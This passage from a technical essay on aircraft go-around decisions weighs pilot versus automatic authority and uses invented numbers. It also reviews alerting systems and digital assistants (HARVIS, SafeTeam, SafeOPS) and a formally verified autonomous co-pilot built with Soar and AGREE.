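The machine's task would also be harder on landing. In the last case of the takeoff model, it only has to continue the takeoff. On an approach, it would have to recognise many different problems, from excess speed to a vehicle on the runway, rather than one engine failure, and then begin a new manoeuvre close to the ground.

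The closest parallel to V1 is the committed-to-stop point after touchdown. The case for letting a machine block a go-around is stronger beyond that point, but the point varies between landings, so the machine would probably have to calculate it each time.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple formula shows how the better choice can change with time. All the numbers here are invented. The expected loss per approach is

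r(1 − d)L + fG

where r is the rate of approaches that would end in an unsafe landing, d is the chance that the decision-maker aborts such a landing in time, and f is the rate of needless aborts. L is the loss from an unsafe landing, and G is the loss from a needless go-around.

Suppose that one approach in 10,000 would end in an unsafe landing (r = 1/10,000), and that such a landing is 1,000 times as bad as a needless go-around (L = 1,000, G = 1). A pilot aborts 86% of the unsafe landings when there are 8 seconds to act, but only 29% when there are 3. The machine aborts 80% in either case, but makes ten times as many needless go-arounds as the pilot.

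| Decision-maker | d | f | Loss from missed aborts | Loss from needless aborts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with 8 seconds | 0.86 | 1/10,000 | 0.0140 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| Pilot with 3 seconds | 0.29 | 1/10,000 | 0.0710 | 0.0001 | 0.071 |
| Machine | 0.80 | 1/1,000 | 0.0200 | 0.0010 | 0.021 |

The pilot is the better choice when 8 seconds remain before touchdown, and the machine is better when only 3 remain. At the descent rate used earlier, the aircraft is about 100 feet above the runway with 8 seconds left and about 37 feet above it with 3 seconds left.

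A condition for preferring the machine makes it easier to test the inputs. It has the lower expected loss when

rL(d of machine − d of pilot) > G(f of machine − f of pilot)

With 8 seconds, the pilot catches more unsafe landings and makes fewer needless aborts, so the pilot is better whatever the values of r, L and G. With 3 seconds, the left side (0.051) is about 57 times the right side (0.0009), so the machine is better. It would remain better until unsafe landings became rarer than about one in 570,000 approaches, or until it needlessly aborted about one approach in 20.

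Errors in the inputs multiply, so that margin is less safe than it looks. If the true rate of unsafe landings were one-eighth as high and a needless go-around were eight times worse, the pilot would be the better choice even with 3 seconds. G is the most doubtful input because it should not be constant. A go-around from 37 feet is riskier than one from 1,000, so each false alarm does more harm at the heights where the machine reacts better than the pilot. If G at that height were more than about 57, or roughly one-eighteenth of the harm of an unsafe landing, authority should stay with the pilot.

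The changeover also requires the machine's detection rate to lie between the pilot's two values. If it rose from 80% to 87%, with no more false alarms, the machine would be slightly better at both times and there would be no reason to transfer authority. A designer would need the whole curve of pilot performance against time to find the exact changeover point. One curve that fits both of the pilot's values is a log-normal distribution of reaction times with a median of 4.2 seconds and a spread of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale. On that curve, the machine becomes the better choice below about 6.8 seconds, or 84 feet. If the machine caught only 70% of unsafe landings, the changeover would fall to 5.7 seconds.

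The pilot and the machine could also both have the power to abort, just as either of two airline pilots may call a go-around. If they miss unsafe landings independently, the chance that both miss one with 3 seconds left is 0.71 × 0.20, or about 14%. Even if their needless aborts never overlap, the expected loss is 0.015 with 3 seconds left and 0.004 with 8 seconds left. Both figures are lower than the expected loss when only the better party can abort with the same time left.

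The assumption that the pilot and the machine miss unsafe landings independently is generous, because fog or a misleading signal may affect both. If the machine caught only unsafe landings that the pilot would have caught anyway, adding it would make things slightly worse with 8 seconds left. A pilot may also become less watchful with the machine there. Inagaki describes an experiment in which 20 students used a simulated cruise control that warned them when the car ahead braked too hard for the system to cope. When the system failed to warn them after seven correct warnings in a row, the students braked significantly later than before. Still, in the invented example with 8 seconds left, the combination would do worse than the pilot alone only if the share of unsafe landings the pilot caught fell from 86% to below about 35%.

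If either party can abort, the pilot keeps the power to order a go-around but loses the power to insist on landing.

### Whether the pilot should always have the final say

Many designers would object to that loss. Charles Billings and David Woods set out the principle of human-centred automation, under which the human must keep final authority over the machine. The US rule on the pilot in command is consistent with this principle, and the pilot also has the final say in a formally verified case study of an aborted landing with an autonomous co-pilot.

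One good practical reason for the principle, which Inagaki (2005) notes in *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, is that designers cannot foresee every event in a system's lifetime, so operators have to adapt it to situations that nobody planned for. For example, a pilot may know that the flaps are damaged when the computer has no data on the damage. Another reason is that computers can fail or receive wrong data. If a faulty computer can take authority at any time, the crew have to watch it constantly on top of their other work.

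The case against the principle is that a pilot may not have time to direct the machine in a sudden emergency. William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive systems, observed that people need help most when they are least able to ask for it. A pilot who had time to instruct and supervise the machine could probably do the task without it.

Existing airliner warnings mostly give pilots more time to act than a late landing decision does. A collision-avoidance system advises a climb or descent 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft are closest, and pilots should respond within 5 seconds. A terrain warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before impact. In both cases the pilot flies the manoeuvre, but Auto GCAS, a system for combat aircraft, pulls up by itself if the pilot does not respond to a terrain warning.

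Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, put the argument in terms of probability, using cars as their example. Their computer looks for danger and then checks whether the driver is already braking. If it only gives a warning, the chance of preventing an accident is

P(detects the danger) × P(detects that the driver is not braking) × P(driver responds to the warning)

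If the computer brakes by itself, the last factor drops out. Since that factor is at most 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many accidents as a warning from the same computer.

This covers only dangerous situations. In safe situations, the two designs intervene equally often but with different consequences. A false warning annoys the driver, whereas sudden braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision. Similarly, a false go-around warning takes some of the crew's attention, while an automatic go-around commits them to the manoeuvre. The formula therefore supports automatic action only when detection is reliable enough, or the response to warnings poor enough, to justify the false interventions.

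People also seem to mind some interventions more than others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments. In other work, Inagaki and Moray (1999) found that trust in a system that could take authority was high when the automation was reliable and low when it was not, so acceptance would probably fall if the computer made errors.

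Pilots could experience an automatic go-around as help or as a prohibition. In the FAA and NASA trial, most reports after unstable landings described the approach as stable, and those pilots might welcome a machine that acted on something they had missed. Pilots who think the limits are too strict and fully intend to land would experience it as a prohibition. They might also fight the controls, and a similar struggle between pilot and autopilot preceded the 1994 crash at Nagoya.

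Inagaki responds to the principle by suggesting that operators could approve automatic life-saving actions in advance. The human would still choose, but before the flight, with time to think. He illustrates the idea with a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilots responded to the terrain warning at once with full thrust, but they had left the speed brakes extended from their descent. Inagaki thinks a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have prevented the crash, and he finds it hard to imagine why a pilot would want full thrust and speed brakes together.

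Advance approval is easiest to defend in a case like Cali, where the machine completes an action that the pilots have already chosen. But an automatic go-around can reverse the pilots' choice to land. Advance approval would also apply in situations that neither the pilots nor the designers had imagined, and those situations were the main reason for keeping a human in charge.

### Responsibility without control

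Transferring authority does not automatically transfer responsibility. Suppose a machine starts a needless go-around at 40 feet and the aircraft is damaged. Under the US rule, the pilot in command is still directly responsible for the aircraft's operation, even if the pilot had no time to stop the machine.

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace professor, sees this mismatch as a general flaw in how designers introduce autonomy. In Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace*, she warns that the machine can act freely while the human "cannot delegate responsibility for the safe outcome". The human must watch for subtle problems and then take over instantly, often in situations that pilots rarely practise. She points out that people are poor at this kind of monitoring, and that most autonomous systems cannot detect their own limits and signal for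 help.

Leaving full authority with the pilot does not always solve the problem, because a pilot with only 3 seconds to act may have very little chance of using it. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that if someone had too little time to decide and act, it may be unwise to hold them responsible for an accident just because the rules gave them all the authority. In the invented example, the pilot with 3 seconds would miss 71% of the unsafe landings without being careless.

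In an article presented in Mälardalen University's *Who is responsible when AI goes wrong?*, Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic rejects the idea that one person is always responsible and argues that AI systems themselves must share accountability. It is hard to see what this would mean in a cockpit, because a go-around computer cannot pay compensation or lose a licence. In practice, accountability would fall on the manufacturer, the airline or the regulator that approved the system.

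Those organisations could agree before the flight to take responsibility for the machine's decisions below a set height. The agreement would be hard to apply, because many problems that appear below that height begin above it. If a crew reaches 84 feet much too fast and the machine then starts a go-around that ends in an accident, both the pilots' approach and the machine's decision contributed to it.

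## Alerts and digital assistants that advise a go-around

An alerting system can detect a bad approach and leave the crew to decide what to do about it. But the crew can ignore a correct alert as easily as a false one.

### Alerts that airliners already carry

Existing alerts mostly compare the flight with fixed limits. Honeywell's SmartLanding checks speed, height relative to the approach path and flap setting during roughly the last 1,000 feet. A voice calls "too fast", "too high" or "flaps", and if the crew have not corrected the problem by about 450 feet, the call changes to "unstable". The checks end at that height, so they give no warning of an approach that goes wrong at 200 feet.

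From a few hundred feet until touchdown, Airbus's runway overrun warning system keeps estimating where the aircraft would stop. If the runway would be too short when wet, an amber message beginning with "if wet" appears on the pilots' main display, leaving them to judge the state of the runway. If it would be too short even when dry, the message is red, and a voice warning follows closer to the ground. After touchdown, a companion function calls for harder braking and full reverse thrust.

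Both products are certified and in airline service. European rules require some form of overrun alert on large airliners that enter service from 2025, but many older aircraft still fly without one.

Alerts about occupied runways have mostly gone to controllers. At many large US airports, a surveillance system tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and sounds an alarm in the tower if a landing aircraft is heading for an occupied runway. The controller then has to radio the crew. If that takes five seconds, the aircraft descends about another 60 feet. Honeywell has demonstrated a system called SURF-A that alerts the pilots directly, using the positions that other aircraft broadcast, and aimed to have it certified in 2026. It would not detect vehicles that don't broadcast their position.

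Crews can also silence some alerts. SafeTeam's *Human Factors Design Principles for a Stabilised Approach Digital Assistant* (2023), a design study from an EU research project, includes the cockpit panel pilots use to switch off parts of the ground-proximity warning system. For example, a crew landing with jammed flaps does not need repeated warnings about the flap setting.

### HARVIS: learning from pilots' judgement

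HARVIS, an EU-funded project on assistants for single-pilot airliners, started from the fact that crews continue most unstable approaches. Its designers expected an assistant based only on standard procedures to conflict with the pilot flying.

*Toward a Non Stabilized Approach assistant based on human expertise* proposes training an algorithm on pilots' judgements. Pilots would view segments of real recorded approaches on a web page that reproduced parts of the flight deck, along with constraints such as fuel or traffic, and judge whether a go-around was necessary. The trained algorithm would then recognise similar situations in flight. The assistant was meant to be unobtrusive during a good approach and become more insistent as the approach got worse. It would give advice but never operate the controls, partly so that pilots kept up their manual flying skills.

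An assistant trained on pilots' opinions could reproduce their tolerance for unstable approaches. The designers' best answer is that pilots often admit after landing that they should have gone around. A pilot judging a recording at a desk isn't tired, committed to landing or trying to please a captain, so the answers may be stricter than the same pilot's decisions in the air. But that pilot also bears none of the consequences of a go-around. And if hundreds of pilots share a mistaken belief, such as that a little extra speed at 50 feet is harmless, the assistant would learn it too.

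The other part of the design concerned callouts. A human pilot monitoring may say nothing about a deviation after seeing that a colleague has noticed it and is correcting it. HARVIS planned to imitate this with an eye tracker, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. The assistant would make fewer announcements about a deviation if the pilot was looking frequently at the instrument that showed it. This should reduce needless callouts, but a pilot can look at an instrument without understanding that its reading is outside the limits, and pilots in the FAA and NASA trial often failed to realise that an approach was unstable. Gaze therefore seems a better reason to withhold a minor callout than to withhold advice to go around.

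Seven professional pilots tried the prototype in an Airbus A320 simulator at ENAC, the French civil aviation university. *HARVIS* (2022), the conference paper on this trial, reports that the assistant improved their go-around decisions and that they generally trusted it. With so few pilots, the improvement is only an encouraging sign. There was no evidence that the assistant reduced their workload, which matters because the project aimed to help one pilot do the work of two. The assistant did help them attend a little more to the wider situation, because they could leave some of the monitoring to it.

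### An assistant for choosing another airport

The second HARVIS prototype dealt with the decision to divert, which often follows a go-around. That decision can also influence whether a pilot goes around, since a pilot who knows where else to land has less reason to force the first approach.

*HARVIS*, a companion paper by Bejarano, Rodríguez Vázquez and colleagues (2022), describes how the assistant ranks nearby airports by factors such as distance, fuel, weather, runway length and facilities, and shows the list on a tablet. Pilots can ask for details or change the ranking by touch or voice. In a minor emergency, one neural network predicts the landing runway from the weather report, and another uses the tracks of earlier flights to predict a route. In a severe emergency, when controllers would clear other traffic out of the way, a search algorithm builds many possible paths from straight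 lines and turns that the aircraft can fly, until some of them reach a runway.

Eight professional pilots, with an average of 5,537 flying hours, tried the assistant in the same simulator. Four had been captains and four had only been first officers. Each flew two scenarios on a flight from Malaga to Munich. In one, the assistant detected an engine failure by itself, and in the other the pilot told it about a medical emergency on board.

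The pilots took an average of 4 minutes 37 seconds to choose an airport after the engine failure and 3 minutes 37 seconds in the medical scenario. Bejarano and colleagues consider this quick compared with the usual process, in which pilots request weather and airport details one by one. But they report no runs without the assistant to compare these times with. The medical scenario came second, so practice may explain some of the difference between the two times.

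All eight pilots found the assistant useful, and seven would use it in operations. The eighth liked the idea but not the current design. The pilots did not always follow the assistant's ranking. After the engine failure, some passed over the top suggestion in favor of an airport with a longer runway or a maintenance hangar. In the medical scenario, four chose an airport further away because they thought a big airport would have better emergency care. Five could not say what they would have done without the assistant, because they would have needed more information first.

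The pilots' main complaint was that the assistant displayed too much data, which added to their workload. They also missed having somebody to argue with, because a human colleague may ask why a pilot prefers one airport to another, while the assistant presented raw information and never challenged the choice. This is a serious gap if the assistant is to replace the pilot monitoring, whose objections are one of the main safeguards against a bad decision to continue.

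In a later trial that included the missing comparison, the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) had 21 commercial pilots fly each of three situations twice in a cockpit simulator, once with a digital assistant and once without it. The trial ran from 29 September to 30 October 2025 as part of a European project called JARVIS. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the assistant, AIR-DA, which helped pilots follow controllers' instructions on the ground, make decisions in the cruise and prepare for arrival and landing. The researchers recorded the pilots' gaze, workload, awareness of the situation, trust and strategic decisions.

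DLR was still evaluating the data in November 2025 and does not appear to have published results by October 2026. The results should provide better evidence than HARVIS could on whether an assistant reduces workload. They may reveal little about go-arounds, because DLR's description mentions preparation for landing but not advice to abandon one.

### SafeTeam: predicting an unstable approach

SafeTeam, the project behind the design study above, addressed the last few miles before the runway, which neither the diversion assistant nor AIR-DA covers. When an aircraft is 4 nautical miles from the runway, at about 1,300 feet, SafeTeam's assistant predicts whether the approach will become unstable. If so, a yellow "STABILIZE" message appears on the pilot's main display. The message is meant to help the crew correct the approach before the 1,000-foot check, or to prepare them for a go-around if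 they can't.

The prediction comes from an earlier EU project, SafeClouds.eu. Its researchers labelled recorded airline approaches as stable or unstable using limits on speed, descent rate, flight path, flaps, landing gear and engine power. They combined the recordings with weather reports and computed about 600 values for each approach. They compared seven machine-learning methods and chose LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. Only about 5% of approaches were unstable, so they generated artificial examples for training.

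SafeTeam's predictor had a precision of 85%, meaning that 85% of its alerts were right, and a recall of 53%, meaning that it caught 53% of unstable approaches. In 1,000 approaches, 50 of them unstable, it would give about 31 alerts, of which 27 would be right, and would miss 23 unstable approaches. If the crew saw no message, their approach would still have about a 2.4% chance of being unstable. That is lower than the original 5%, but not low enough for the crew to assume that the approach is stable.

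SafeClouds.eu also built a neural network that uses measurements from the whole approach, in sequence, and can update its prediction. It caught 98% of unstable cases, but its precision was 77%, meaning that 23% of its alarms were false. SafeTeam suggests that some of these false alarms were approaches that were becoming unstable until the pilots corrected them. Any such predictor is hard to score, because if a crew responds to a useful warning and fixes the problem, the flight recording shows a stable approach and the warning counts as a false alarm.

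The predictor performed much worse in a new setting. *Human-machine collaboration in destabilised approaches* (Beller, Bjurling and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a simulator at the Technical University of Munich re-flew 88 unstable approaches from an airline that had supplied no training data. The predictor caught 21 of them, or 24%. The simulated aircraft was also a Dornier 728, a smaller jet than the Airbus A320 family on which the predictor had trained, so the researchers could not tell whether the airline, the airports or the aircraft caused the drop. They added 8 knots to the speed signal to allow for the Dornier's slower approach. They also made the alert easier to trigger, which should catch more unstable approaches but produce more false alarms.

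Airline pilots then flew 24 approaches to Munich in the simulator, some with a short intercept that left less distance to settle on the ILS. Beller and colleagues conclude that the results support the assistant's potential to improve compliance with go-around rules. Pilots generally liked the display. The assistant was also meant to prevent avoidable go-arounds, but it did not fully do so because it fell short on high-speed approaches.

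The claim about compliance needs some caution. Beller and colleagues acknowledge that properly comparing assisted and unassisted approaches would need many more pilots and flights, so they focused on situation awareness, workload and trust. These may be necessary for better decisions, but improving them would not prove that crews go around more often.

Even a perfect prediction would come too late to correct some high-speed approaches. An aircraft travels about one nautical mile between the prediction at 4 miles and the 1,000-foot check, and can lose about 15 knots in that distance. The trial allowed up to 10 knots above reference speed at 1,000 feet, so a crew more than 25 knots above it at 4 miles could not meet the limit. Taking five seconds to react would lower that threshold by another 3 knots. The warning would still give these crews time to prepare for the go-around.

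### How many alerts are right

A pilot who hears an alert needs to know how likely it is to be true. This depends on how common the problem is as well as on how good the detector is. If p is the share of approaches with the problem, d the share of those that the system detects, and q the share of normal approaches that set off a false alarm, then

share of alerts that are right = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)q)

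The table shows this calculation for two alerts with invented accuracy figures. The first detects 90% of unsafe approaches, which make up 4% of all approaches, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The 4% is close to the rate of unstable approaches in one study that SafeTeam reviews, which found 3,115 among 79,766 approaches (3.9%). The second alert detects 99% of blocked runways, which occur once in 10,000 approaches, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

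| | Unsafe approach | Blocked runway |
|---|---|---|
| Approaches | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Real problems | 40 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 36 | 99 |
| Missed problems | 4 | 1 |
| False alerts | 48 | 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 43% | 9% |

The runway alert is the better detector by both measures, but ten out of eleven of its alerts are false. A pilot who makes 300 approaches a year would get an alert about every three years. Over a 30-year career, that pilot would get, on average, about nine false alerts and slightly less than one real one, and could naturally conclude that the system doesn't work.

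Ignoring the blocked-runway alert would also be a mistake. After the alert, the chance that the runway is blocked is 9%, compared with 0.01% before it. Going around is the better choice if landing on a blocked runway is more than about ten times as bad as a needless go-around, which it surely is. The unstable-approach alert is right more often, but most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, so a correct alert usually concerns a much smaller danger. Pilots may therefore have more reason to obey the blocked-runway alert, even though it is usually wrong.

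Published precision figures can mislead for the same reason. The SafeClouds.eu neural network had a precision of 77% and wrongly flagged about 6% of stable cases. These figures imply that around 17% of the test cases were unstable, several times the share in airline service. If only 4% of cases were unstable and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 40% of its alerts would be correct, rather than 77%.

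The labelling for an early predictor for landings at Newark counted nearly half of all approaches as unstable between 1,000 feet and the runway. SafeTeam considered that share too high for the results to be conclusive.

If an assistant reduced unsafe approaches, its alerts would also become less reliable. Suppose crews respond to the first alert in the table by flying better, and unsafe approaches fall from 4% to 1%. Only 15% of its alerts would then be correct, even though the detector works exactly as before.

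Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring a second check before the alert sounds. If each check detected 99% of blocked runways and wrongly flagged 0.1% of clear ones, and the two checks' errors were independent, about 99% of alerts would be correct and the system would still catch 98% of blocked runways. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a wrong position report may well still be wrong a second later. If half of the false detections persisted into the second check, only about 16% of alerts would be correct. A check from a different kind of sensor would help more than repeating the same one. With either method, the aircraft descends about 12 feet during each extra second of checking.

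### SafeOPS: warning the controller

SafeOPS, a project that ran from 2021 to 2022, built a prototype for air traffic controllers that estimates the likelihood of a go-around by comparing an approaching flight with earlier traffic at the same airport. When a crew goes around unexpectedly, the controller must act quickly to keep the aircraft apart from others, including any that has just taken off. Early warning would give the controller time to prepare.

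An algorithm that learns from crews' behaviour predicts what they will do, rather than advising them on what they should do. Crews land from nearly all unstable approaches, so the algorithm will learn to expect a landing even when the rules require a go-around. In the study of 79,766 approaches that SafeTeam reviews, only 36% of go-arounds followed an unstable approach. To predict the rest, the algorithm would need other signs, and the flight data may contain none when a vehicle strays onto the runway.

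Go-arounds are also rare. The same study counted 215, or 0.27% of approaches. At the 90% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate used above, fewer than 5% of alerts to controllers would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 400.

Humm and Abate (2022), in *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information*, discussed the design with controllers and other specialists in eleven workshops. They point out that controllers are used to alerts with a definite meaning, such as a conflict alert, which warns that two aircraft will collide if they continue on their present paths. A go-around prediction is uncertain even if all the data are correct, and a controller has no obvious way to treat an 80% chance differently from an 85% chance.

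In the prototype, the aircraft's call sign on the controller's screen changes colour when the system predicts a go-around, and changes back after the manoeuvre. The controller can read this quickly, but somebody still has to choose the probability at which the colour changes, and the controller can't see whether a predicted go-around is borderline or almost certain. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SafeOPS*, a summary from the EU's air traffic research partnership, lists false predictions and overconfidence among the risks. It leaves open whether the predictions are accurate enough to improve safety.

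A controller can use an uncertain warning with little disruption, for instance to plan a heading in advance. Holding back a departing aircraft because of a false alarm is more disruptive, since it delays traffic. How accurate the tool needs to be therefore depends on what controllers would do with its warnings.

### Explanation, trust and late advice

In the HARVIS approach trial, pilots appeared to need to understand the reason for a go-around alert in order to trust it. But an explanation takes time to read, and a crew at 200 feet has about 16 seconds before touchdown. Pilots in the diversion trial found the information excessive even though they had minutes to decide.

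SmartLanding's "too fast" alert identifies the problem but leaves the pilot to choose the action. SafeTeam's "STABILIZE" gives an action, but the pilot has to find the deviation before correcting it. A spoken "too fast, go around" would give both the problem and the action in about a second.

Such a short explanation is easy to give when an alert comes from a fixed limit, but hard when it comes from a learned predictor. In the SafeClouds.eu predictor, the most influential input was air pressure at the destination, followed by measures such as the speed at 4 miles. Pressure may stand in for weather or for something about particular airports, but a pilot can't correct it, and being told about it would be unlikely to inspire confidence in the alert. An input's importance across thousands of flights also doesn't explain why one flight triggered an alert. SafeTeam suggests newer techniques that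 estimate how much each input contributed to a single prediction. These could identify excess speed as the main reason for an alert on a given approach, but they describe the algorithm's calculation and can't establish that speed will cause the approach to become unstable.

Much of the explaining can happen on the ground. Some pilots in the diversion trial said they would trust the assistant more if they knew how it produced its information, how reliable it was and how recent the data were. Training could cover the first two. For a runway alert, training could also explain that most alerts will be false and why a go-around is still right, as pilots are unlikely to work this out from experience. An airline could also review recorded alerts with crews after the flight, which would give pilots the feedback on unstable approaches that many said they did not get.

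Pilots can also trust an assistant too much. Complacency was one of the main subjects in the HARVIS discussions, and an assistant that misses nearly half of unstable approaches would be dangerous if pilots assumed that no alert meant a stable approach. A designer could reduce the risk by keeping the pilot's own checks at 1,000 and 500 feet and adding the assistant to them. This would give up most of any reduction in workload, but the HARVIS trial did not find one.

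Waiting for better evidence makes an alert more accurate but leaves less time to act on it. The Newark predictor caught 46% of its target cases at 10 miles from the runway, 64% at 6 miles and 76% at 3 miles. These percentages rely on doubtful labels, but the trend is to be expected. In another comparison of twelve predictors, accuracy fell as the forecast moved from 5 to 40 seconds ahead.

SafeTeam gives the advice in stages, with a prediction at 4 miles and then a clear indication if the aircraft breaks the limits. More errors are acceptable in the first message, because a crew that responds to it only has to check the speed and flight path or get ready to go around. The second message is based on a measurement, so it should be right far more often. At 140 knots, it comes about 26 seconds after the first if the aircraft is unstable at 1,000 feet.

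Staging does not help when a vehicle enters the runway with the aircraft at 100 feet. The crew would have 8 seconds before touchdown, and if they took 3 seconds to understand the alert and react, the aircraft would be at about 63 feet when the go-around began. At that height the pilots have no time to check whether the alert is correct, so they have to decide in advance to obey it.

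## An autonomous co-pilot in an aborted-landing scenario

The assistants in the HARVIS and SafeTeam trials helped pilots judge an approach or choose another airport. In a NASA-funded project called AHMIIAS (Assured Human Machine Interface for Increasingly Autonomous Systems), researchers at the avionics company Collins Aerospace and the Florida Institute of Technology built a co-pilot program for an aborted landing. An increasingly autonomous system performs more functions without human input than the systems in use today. The researchers then tried to prove mathematically that the program and a human pilot would work together as intended.

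### The blocked landing pad

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) presents a case study in urban air mobility, meaning short passenger flights in and around cities. The aircraft is an AW609, a tiltrotor that can land vertically like a helicopter.

Before the landing, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal. The co-pilot compares the GPS position with one from a lidar, which measures distances with a laser, and one from an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which tracks the aircraft's movement. The lidar and IMU positions agree with each other but not with the GPS, so the co-pilot reports the GPS as unreliable and shows the position from the other two. The pilot can accept or reject this.

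While preparing to land, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls for an aborted landing. The call brings up a rerouting checklist, which includes a reminder about the unreliable GPS and the correct position. The co-pilot then calculates routes to other landing sites and presents the best one with the reasons for choosing it. The pilot either accepts this route or asks for alternatives and picks one after reading the reasons for each.

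| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Notice the damaged vehicle | Pilot |
| Decide to abort and call it | Pilot |
| Show the checklist and the GPS reminder | Co-pilot, after the pilot's call |
| Find other sites and routes | Co-pilot, with supporting software |
| Propose the best site and give reasons | Co-pilot |
| Accept the site or choose another | Pilot |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not specify who flies the climb away from the pad. In their design the co-pilot acts in an emergency only on the pilot's command, so the pilot would have to fly the climb or order it.

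The autonomous co-pilot therefore has no part in the decision to abort the landing. The pilot acquires the information, analyses it and chooses, and if the pilot overlooks the vehicle, the co-pilot cannot catch the mistake in this scenario. The researchers deliberately designed one scenario in which the co-pilot notices the problem first and another in which the pilot does.

The co-pilot helps with the slower decision about where to go next. Pilots in the HARVIS diversion trial took about four minutes to decide even with an assistant, so a ranked list of options could help a pilot who is also flying the aircraft alone.

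### From crew rules to requirements

The researchers took two rules from crew resource management. A crew member who passes on information should wait for the other person to confirm receiving it. And the pilot in command listens to the rest of the crew but makes the final decision.

To turn these rules into software, the researchers worked out what each one required of the display and then of the program. For example, when the co-pilot detects an unreliable sensor, CRM requires it to tell the pilot and let the pilot decide whether to keep using that sensor. The display therefore needs a message about the sensor and a way for the pilot to answer "agree" or "disagree". From this, they wrote a requirement precise enough to check by computer: if the pilot disagrees that the sensor in use is unreliable, the system must not change it.

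That requirement protects the pilot's authority, but it does not protect the aircraft from a pilot who is wrong about the sensor.

The design also leaves out the airline rule that either pilot may call a go-around. Under that rule, a human first officer who saw the damaged vehicle could stop the landing. The AHMIIAS co-pilot cannot, because the pilot alone judges whether the landing area is safe.

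### Rules in Soar and flights in X-Plane

The co-pilot consists of if-then rules written in Soar, a system for building programs that imitate human reasoning. In each cycle, Soar compares the rules with the current situation, proposes the actions whose conditions hold, selects one and carries it out. For example, one rule proposes the takeoff action if the aircraft is in the takeoff phase and in vertical flight with its throttle below 0.9, where 1.0 is the maximum. Other groups of rules cover sensor errors, landing, aborted landing and final touchdown.

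The researchers chose Soar partly because its rules are close to formal logic, which makes them easier to verify. The neural network that predicted unstable approaches in SafeClouds.eu has no comparable list of rules to examine.

They connected the co-pilot to X-Plane, a flight simulator with a detailed model of the AW609. A display showed the position from each sensor and let the pilot call an abort. A test panel could add an error to the GPS reading. A separate Java program compared the sensor positions, found nearby airports and worked out routes over less populated areas.

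Keeping the calculations out of Soar made the co-pilot's rules easier to verify. But the formal proofs then cover only those rules, not the Java program that finds the landing sites. If that program left out a hospital helipad or used an old map, the co-pilot could recommend a poor site while still meeting all its verified requirements.

The connection between the programs also caused a fault. Commands from Soar took a moment to take effect, and the co-pilot reissued them in the meantime. The researchers fixed this by storing each command and blocking repeats until it had taken effect.

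### A contract for each member of the team

The researchers modelled the whole team in AADL, a standard language for describing the parts of a computer-controlled system and how they connect. The model treats the pilot as a component, alongside the co-pilot, the three position sensors and a sensor that detects weight on the wheels. Once there is weight on the wheels, the landing is complete and the pilot can no longer call an abort.

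Software requirements can't be imposed on a person, so the researchers wrote down the behaviour they expected from the pilot. They suggested that the display could enforce some of it, for instance by greying out the abort button when the aircraft is not landing. This would prevent some mistakes, but if the system misjudged the phase of flight, the pilot could be unable to use the button when the aircraft had to go around.

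A tool called AGREE adds a contract to each component in the AADL model that specifies what the component assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. AGREE then checks whether the contracts together imply a property of the whole team. This method, called assume-guarantee reasoning, works for large systems because the check doesn't depend on how each component does its job. AGREE can also check whether a component's requirements contradict each other.

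The 2021 paper lists nine properties of the team. One is that the pilot responds to alerts about unreliable sensors. Three others rule out having only one reliable sensor. These three follow from the definition of reliability, which counts a sensor as reliable if its position reading is close enough to that of at least one other sensor. How close depends on height above the ground. If the GPS and lidar readings are close enough, both sensors are reliable, so there can't be just one. By the same definition, two sensors with the same error could count as reliable while a correct one counts as unreliable.

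The remaining five properties concern which sensor the aircraft uses. The most interesting one limits how long it can keep using a bad sensor. For the GPS, define four statements about a time step t:

- A(t): the aircraft is using the GPS
- R(t): the co-pilot judges the GPS reliable
- D(t): the pilot disagrees that the GPS is unreliable
- S(t): at least one reliable sensor is available

The property is then

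A(t) ∧ ¬R(t) ⇒ D(t) ∨ R(t−1) ∨ ¬S(t−1)

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "implies". In words, the aircraft can be using an unreliable GPS only if the pilot has disagreed with the co-pilot, the GPS has only just become unreliable, or there was no reliable sensor one step earlier.

A proof by contradiction shows that this follows from the contracts. Suppose the property fails. Then the GPS was unreliable one step earlier, when a reliable sensor was available, and the pilot has not disagreed, yet the aircraft is now using the GPS. The pilot's contract requires an answer to the earlier alert, so the pilot must have agreed. The co-pilot's contract then requires a switch to the recommended sensor, which must be reliable and therefore can't be the GPS. This contradicts the assumption that the aircraft is using the GPS.

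The argument depends on the pilot always answering and the co-pilot recommending only reliable sensors. The team later examined what happens when the pilot doesn't always answer. The co-pilot they built also recommended unreliable sensors.

### Checking the co-pilot's own rules

AGREE shows what the team will do if the co-pilot meets its contract. To find out whether the Soar rules met their requirements, the researchers used model checking. A model checker covers every sequence of states that a model can go through, while a simulation covers only the runs that somebody decides to try. The checker either confirms that a property always holds or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run that violates the property.

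The team wrote a program that translates Soar rules into the language of the model checker nuXmv. Each rule becomes a conditional statement about how a variable changes from one step to the next. nuXmv represents sets of states as formulas, so it can handle quantities such as altitude without listing every value.

Properties in nuXmv use temporal logic, in which G means "always" and F means "at some later point". One of the published examples has this form:

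G(the GPS error is over the limit → F the co-pilot marks the GPS as unreliable)

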